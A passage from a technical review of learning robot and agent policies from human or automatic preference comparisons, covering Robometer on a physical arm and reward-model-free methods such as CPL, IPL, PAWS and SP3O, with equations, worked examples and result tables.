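No person judges these pairs. A separate output of the model takes both videos and predicts which is better, whereas the Bradley-Terry approach computes the preference from the predicted rewards. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only through the network weights that the preference and reward outputs share. The progress labels fix the reward's zero point and scale, which comparisons alone would leave undetermined.

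Liang and colleagues used recordings from six scenes that were not in the training data to test what the comparisons contribute. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, and −1 if it reverses them. The last column shows the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

| Training data and labels | Ranking score | Success minus failure |
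|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Without ties, a score of 0.31 means that the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. Comparisons therefore helped even without new recordings of failures. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, fine-tuning the whole model also raised the ranking score, from 0.44 to 0.80.

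The reward model was then used to train a physical arm. The arm started with π0, a large network (a vision-language-action policy) that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The learning algorithm kept π0's weights fixed and learned to choose the random input from which π0 generates movements. A person reset the scene, but the reward model's output determined when an attempt counted as a success.

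On a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% after 10,000 steps with Robometer, and reached 55% with RoboReward, a model trained to predict progress scores. Chance could explain this difference, because there were only 20 trials with each model (17 successes against 11, p = 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

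This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning on a physical arm can work with a reward model trained partly on comparisons. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons, because Liang and colleagues tested versions without them only on recordings and in simulation. In two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with the full model than with those versions.

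The model can also miss an important event in a long task because it processes only a small sample of frames. It can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until something visibly goes wrong. Its training data include no labels for dangerous states, so a high progress score doesn't mean the movement is safe.

### Preferences for vision-language-action policies

Research on large robot policies also uses the word "preference" for feedback that doesn't involve comparing clips. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a preference is a named way of doing a task, such as where to grasp an object. People annotate demonstrations of some tasks with these names. A recogniser trained on the annotated demonstrations then labels demonstrations of new tasks.

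On physical robots, the policy followed the requested preference 92.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new demonstrations. This approach suits preferences that people can name and that already appear in the data, but comparisons remain useful when people can't name what they prefer.

*FDPP* (2025) is closer to the 2017 method. It fine-tunes a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, towards human preferences. The paper leaves tests on longer real-world tasks to future work. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) combines human help during deployment with training on preferences between actions, so that a vision-language-action policy can keep improving while the robot is in use.

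### Comparisons and the alternatives

The physical experiments differ in who made the comparisons and in what the researchers measured.

| | Source of comparisons | Policy trained on the robot? | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | People, six per task | No | Video |
| Hejna and Sadigh | A program, for pre-training | No | Missed by 6 to 19 cm |
| Cao and colleagues | A program, about 1,500 to 8,000 | No | 95% to 100% success |
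| Kadokawa and colleagues | A program, hundreds | No | Video |
| Liang and colleagues | Generated from recordings | Yes | 70% and 85% success |

None of these experiments measured how often a physical robot succeeded after learning from people's comparisons. The high success rates all depend on automatic labels, which are more consistent than a person's. The human answers in *CRED* trained a reward with only a few weights.

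For a task with an obvious end point, a success detector may be enough. In the two simulated tasks, a reward given only for success eventually led to success rates near 100%. With the reward model trained on comparisons, training took a quarter to half as much experience. That difference matters little in a fast simulator, but it could shorten training by days on an arm that needs 75 hours for a million steps. Comparisons also help when more than success matters, because a success detector gives the same reward to a smooth movement and a violent one.

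Demonstrations are better than comparisons at getting a robot arm to do a task at all. Liang and colleagues could improve a policy in 10,000 steps because they started from π0, which had already learned from recorded robot behaviour and succeeded a fifth of the time. Cao and colleagues started without demonstrations, and their policies needed hundreds of thousands of steps to push or pick up a block. Comparisons are most likely to help after a robot has learned from demonstrations, or on machines that people can't easily steer, such as four-legged robots.

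Corrections give more detailed information than comparisons. A person who stops an arm and moves it away from a glass shows when it went wrong and what it should have done, whereas a comparison gives at most one bit about an entire clip. Corrections may also take little extra time if someone already has to supervise the robot for safety. But Cao and colleagues note that corrections often require special equipment, and Hejna and Sadigh note that it is unclear how to turn a physical correction into a change in the reward. Neither paper tests corrections against comparisons using the same amount of human time, so it is still unknown which method teaches a physical robot faster.

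## Is a separate reward model needed?

Most of the methods described so far train a reward model on the person's answers and use it to train the policy. Several newer methods omit the reward model, or use one without ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The case against a reward model

A reward model is one more network to train, and its errors carry over to everything trained on it. Hejna and Sadigh count up to four networks in a typical method: a reward network, two Q-functions and a policy. They found that a reward network underfitted its labels when trained for too few steps and overfitted them when trained for too many, and the policy did worse in both cases. Finding the right stopping point usually requires someone to provide held-out labels.

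Tuning can matter a great deal. In the original experiments on eight data sets that Kim and colleagues had labelled by hand, an ordinary reward network led to an average score of about 68. Hejna and Sadigh raised the average to about 84 by tuning the network more carefully and training it on cropped clips.

Another objection is that the labels constrain only each clip's total reward, while reinforcement learning relies on the reward at each step. The policy can also exploit errors in a separate reward model.

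If people judge clips by regret, as the delivery-game experiments suggest, the standard method learns an advantage function and then spends a lot of unnecessary computation running reinforcement learning on it.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this detour by writing the regret model in terms of the policy itself. Their method, CPL, assumes that the ideal agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, as SAC does:

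$$J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here J(π) is the expected return, ℋ is the entropy of the policy's actions in a state, and α sets the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the best policy doesn't always take the best action. It chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

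The value of the state is V\*(s) = α log Σ e^{Q\*(s,a′)/α}, so the denominator equals e^{V\*(s)/α}. The advantage A\*(s, a) is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

Suppose α = 1 and two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The best policy chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. The state's value is 2.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27.

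Regret is the negative of the advantage, so the regret model can now use the policy's log-probabilities in place of advantages. For a policy π that is still being trained, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^A|s_t^A) - \alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^B|s_t^B)\right)$$

CPL trains the policy as an ordinary classifier, using the usual cross-entropy loss on these predictions. It needs no reward network, Q-function or newly collected behaviour. With α = 1 and no discounting, a clip's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions. If the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.2 and 0.25, the strengths are 0.2 and 0.05. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%.

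Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training language models, is a special case in which every clip has one step and both clips start in the same state.

Using a policy also settles the undetermined constant. Adding a constant to every advantage would multiply all the action probabilities by the same factor, so they would no longer add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited labels from raters who follow the regret model. The proof also requires the policy network to be flexible enough to represent that policy and the rater's discount factor to be known.

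With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the labels compare only actions 1 and 2 and each wins half the time. A policy that chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that nobody has judged. Training without a reward model therefore still risks producing behaviour that the labels don't cover.

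Their remedy multiplies the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Without λ, the loss per label is 0.69 for both policies. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, it is 0.88 for the policy that keeps to the judged actions and 1.43 for the other. They also usually train the policy to imitate the recorded behaviour first.

CPL doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit within a clip either. A label preferring clip A raises the log-probability of every action in it, including any mistakes, and only other comparisons can correct this.

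Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labelled 64-step clips by their regret, which it estimated from an expert agent. The baseline was a reward model followed by implicit Q-learning. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better than the baseline on five of the six tasks when the agent observed the state directly, and about as well on most tasks when the agent learned from images. In the image experiments, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while the baseline had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

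CPL's lead grew when the program labelled every pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million pairs. A person would have to make at least 24,600 comparisons to rank those clips, so this setting suits automatic labels much better than human ones.

To test CPL with human preferences, Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 of the labels from Kim and colleagues per data set. These were too few for CPL alone, so they first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label the rest of the data. This is an extra network trained on the labels, but it isn't a reward model because it never scores individual steps. The table gives the scores, where 100 is expert level.

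| Data set | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did well on the two data sets that include expert behaviour and badly on the Walker's replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the replay labels don't follow the regret model, because one person assigned them using rules planned in advance.

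### Inverse Preference Learning

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), the method of Hejna and Sadigh, keeps the standard assumption that people compare total rewards. It removes the reward network because a Q-function already contains the same information. Normally, an algorithm computes Q-values from rewards. Rearranging the same equation gives the reward that a Q-function implies:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

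If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.09. IPL adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the Q-function until the predictions fit the labels. It alternates this step with the value update from implicit Q-learning, and trains the policy in the same way as implicit Q-learning. IPL therefore still uses reinforcement learning, but the network that represents the Q-function also provides the reward.

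The penalty on large implied rewards is essential. Without it, the score fell from 74 to 10 on the Hopper replay data and from 60 to 5 on the Walker replay data.

On the eight human-labelled data sets, IPL averaged about 79, the same as Preference Transformer, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The carefully tuned reward network did better, at 84, mainly because of one Hopper data set, but IPL varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points against 8.2. With simulated labels on five Meta-World tasks, IPL's average success rate was about 41% with 500 labels and 63% with 4,000, compared with 44% and 60% for the reward network.

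Using IPL instead of an ordinary reward model reduces the parameter count modestly, from about 348,000 to about 279,000. It also makes the changing reward harder to deal with, because the implied reward shifts whenever the value estimates do, even without new labels. Hejna and Sadigh call this instability a core limitation.

### PAWS

Taranovic and colleagues think the main problem is how methods use the learned function, not that they learn one. Their method, PAWS, fits an advantage network to the labels by adding up its predictions over each clip, the same calculation used to fit a reward model. Because the labels constrain only each clip's total, PAWS trains the policy using only those totals.

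The update follows from a constrained optimisation problem, which is to find the distribution of clips with the highest average predicted advantage that stays within a set distance of the recorded data. The solution gives each recorded clip τ a weight that grows exponentially with its total. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions with those weights:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{\tau} e^{\hat{A}(\tau)/\lambda}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t|s_t), \qquad \hat{A}(\tau) = \sum_t\hat{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

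Here λ is a temperature, unrelated to CPL's λ. Suppose λ = 1 and a good four-step clip has a total of 2. The network might give every step 0.5, or it might give the steps 3, −2, 3 and −2. PAWS gives all four actions a weight of 7.4 in both cases. An update that weighted each step separately would give every action a weight of 1.6 in the first case, but the weights would alternate between 20 and 0.14 in the second.

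The temperature controls how selective the policy is. PAWS sets it by choosing the effective number of clips, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a clip's weight. If 100 clips have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, this number is 100. Taranovic and colleagues set it to 10% of the clips for robot-arm tasks and 30% for locomotion. In a separate test on three robot-arm tasks, 10% worked best with 500 labels, but a much larger share worked best with 50 labels.

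To test their explanation, they trained the same kinds of advantage network and changed only the policy update. The table gives average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks, in per cent.

| Advantage network | Labels | Weights for whole clips | Weights for single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 50 | 51 | 40 |
| Transformer | 50 | 52 | 44 |
| Simple network | 500 | 78 | 67 |
| Transformer | 500 | 78 | 63 |

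In another test, the transformer was trained once on 64-step clips, which were then shortened for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. Both results support the claim that totals are more reliable than their parts.

The recordings favour this approach, however. They came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect that single-step weights would do better if good and bad actions were mixed at random within each clip. For example, if a walker strides well and then stumbles in the same clip, PAWS imitates the stumble as strongly as the strides.

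They also compared PAWS with CPL and IPL. With 50 labels, CPL succeeded 43% of the time and IPL 46%, no better than plain imitation at 46%. With 500 labels, CPL reached 68% and IPL 60%, both below the scores given earlier for implicit Q-learning and PAWS. CPL's assumption about the rater can't explain its weak results, because the program chose clips by an expert policy's log-probabilities, as CPL assumes raters do. A more likely cause is the small number of labels, since CPL had beaten a similar baseline with 10,000 labels. Its settings also came from those 10,000-label experiments. With 50 human labels for Door Open, CPL succeeded 56% of the time, well below imitation at 74%.

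On four locomotion tasks with 500 labels, the simple-network version of PAWS had a higher average return than every baseline. With 50 labels its lead was less consistent, and on the Cheetah it scored 810, compared with 1,019 for imitation.

### SP3O

CPL, IPL and PAWS can all learn from a fixed set of recordings. SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, instead collects new behaviour and new labels before each round of policy updates. The 2017 method did much the same, but SP3O does not fit a reward model or a value function.

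The method needs to know how strongly people prefer one clip, which a single answer can't show. It therefore asks about the same pair M times and calculates the fraction p̂ of answers in favour of clip A. If people follow the logistic curve, inverting it gives the difference between the clips' values:

$$D = \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

If 38 of 50 answers favour A, then p̂ is 0.76 and D is about 1.15, with a standard error of about 0.33. If all 50 agree, the formula gives infinity, so a program would have to cap the estimate.

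These differences concern clips, but the method needs the difference in value between two policies. All the clips come from a slightly older reference policy, π_ref. SP3O reweights each pair by how much more or less likely its actions are under the two policies it wants to compare:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^A|s_t^A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^A|s_t^A)}\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^B|s_t^B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^B|s_t^B)}$$

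The old policy is fixed, so increasing this estimate means improving the new policy. If people prefer A, the update makes the actions in A more likely. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every policy, so they cancel in the ratios, and the method also works when outcomes depend on chance. Assmus and colleagues prove that when the reference policy is the current one, clips give the same policy gradient as complete runs, apart from a constant factor.

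The products can become extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action, the product is 1.6 for a five-step clip and 117 for a 50-step clip. SP3O therefore limits the effect of each step's ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, as PPO does.

SP3O assumes that raters also consider how well the agent will do after the clip, which requires them to have a sense of how the current policy behaves. The regret model requires them to know the best possible behaviour, which seems less reasonable to expect. In the robot experiments, though, the simulated teacher used the actual rewards from the rest of the recorded run, which a person watching only the clip wouldn't see.

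Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that also avoid a reward model but compare complete runs. They trained each method for 100 updates on Ant, Cheetah and Swimmer, with 100 random seeds per setting. With the longest episodes, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths beat the other methods on every task. On Swimmer, SP3O's reward per step rose as episodes got longer, while the other methods earned less per step. Choosing the best of three clip lengths after seeing the results favours SP3O somewhat, and the comparison includes no method with a reward model.

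The number of answers needed is the larger obstacle. In each update, the experiments showed the teacher as many steps as there are in 45 pairs of complete runs. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, that is 900 pairs of clips per update. At 50 answers per pair, 100 updates require 4.5 million answers, which would take a person 3,750 hours at three seconds each. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O is practical only where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest that a program, an AI system or a learned preference model could provide it.

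Repeated answers may not be essential. Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to produce less toxic text, setting D to +1 or −1 from a single automatic judgement per pair. SP3O then performed about as well as P3O, one of the three comparison methods. Assmus and colleagues don't report the same test on robots.

### How the methods compare

| | What the labels train | Labels in the control experiments | New behaviour needed? | Random outcomes | Tests with human labels |
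|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Reward network | 50 to 50,000 | Yes, except offline | Can handle them | Many tasks |
| CPL | Policy | 10,000 or more simulated, 100 or 500 human | No | Can handle them if people judge by regret | Four data sets, with an extra network |
| IPL | Q-function | 500 to 4,000 simulated | No | Can handle them in principle | Eight data sets |
| PAWS | Advantage network | 50 or 500 | No | Not analysed | Two tasks, ten people |
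| SP3O | Policy | Millions | Yes | Can handle them | None |

The column on random outcomes is based on theory, because the four newer methods were tested in simulators where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. IPL may handle random outcomes less well than its equation suggests, because it needs the average value of the possible next states, and a recording usually contains only one of them.

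### Reasons to keep the reward model

A reward model can score any amount of behaviour that nobody has judged. This was its original purpose, and it matters most when labels are scarce. CPL in its basic form learns only from labelled clips, so it needed a second network when it had only 100 or 500 human answers.

Other direct methods also depend on unlabelled data. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports results with human labels that match or beat those of methods with a reward model. Its method is designed to use many unlabelled runs alongside the labels. When Taranovic and colleagues tested the method with 500 labels and no unlabelled runs, the success rate was 9% on Sweep Into and 1% on inserting a peg.

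A reward model also lets an agent improve on the behaviour in its recordings. The agent can try a new action, receive a predicted reward and adjust, whereas PAWS can only imitate recorded actions in different proportions. This freedom can also let the agent exploit errors in the reward model, so it is most useful when a person can keep labelling the new behaviour.

A separate reward model makes errors easier to locate, as the comparison of predicted returns in the feeding task showed. CPL doesn't allow this check, because the only reward it provides is α log π(a|s), and the learned policy is always optimal for that reward, however it behaves.

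Finally, a reward model can in principle train another policy, either with a better algorithm or after the environment has changed. In the earlier example of the closed door, a policy learned with CPL would fail, while the true reward would still be correct. The relearning failures show that learned rewards often can't train a new policy well, so only a reward model that has passed a relearning test offers this benefit. Someone who needs one policy for one environment, and already has thousands of labels on recorded behaviour, loses little by using CPL.
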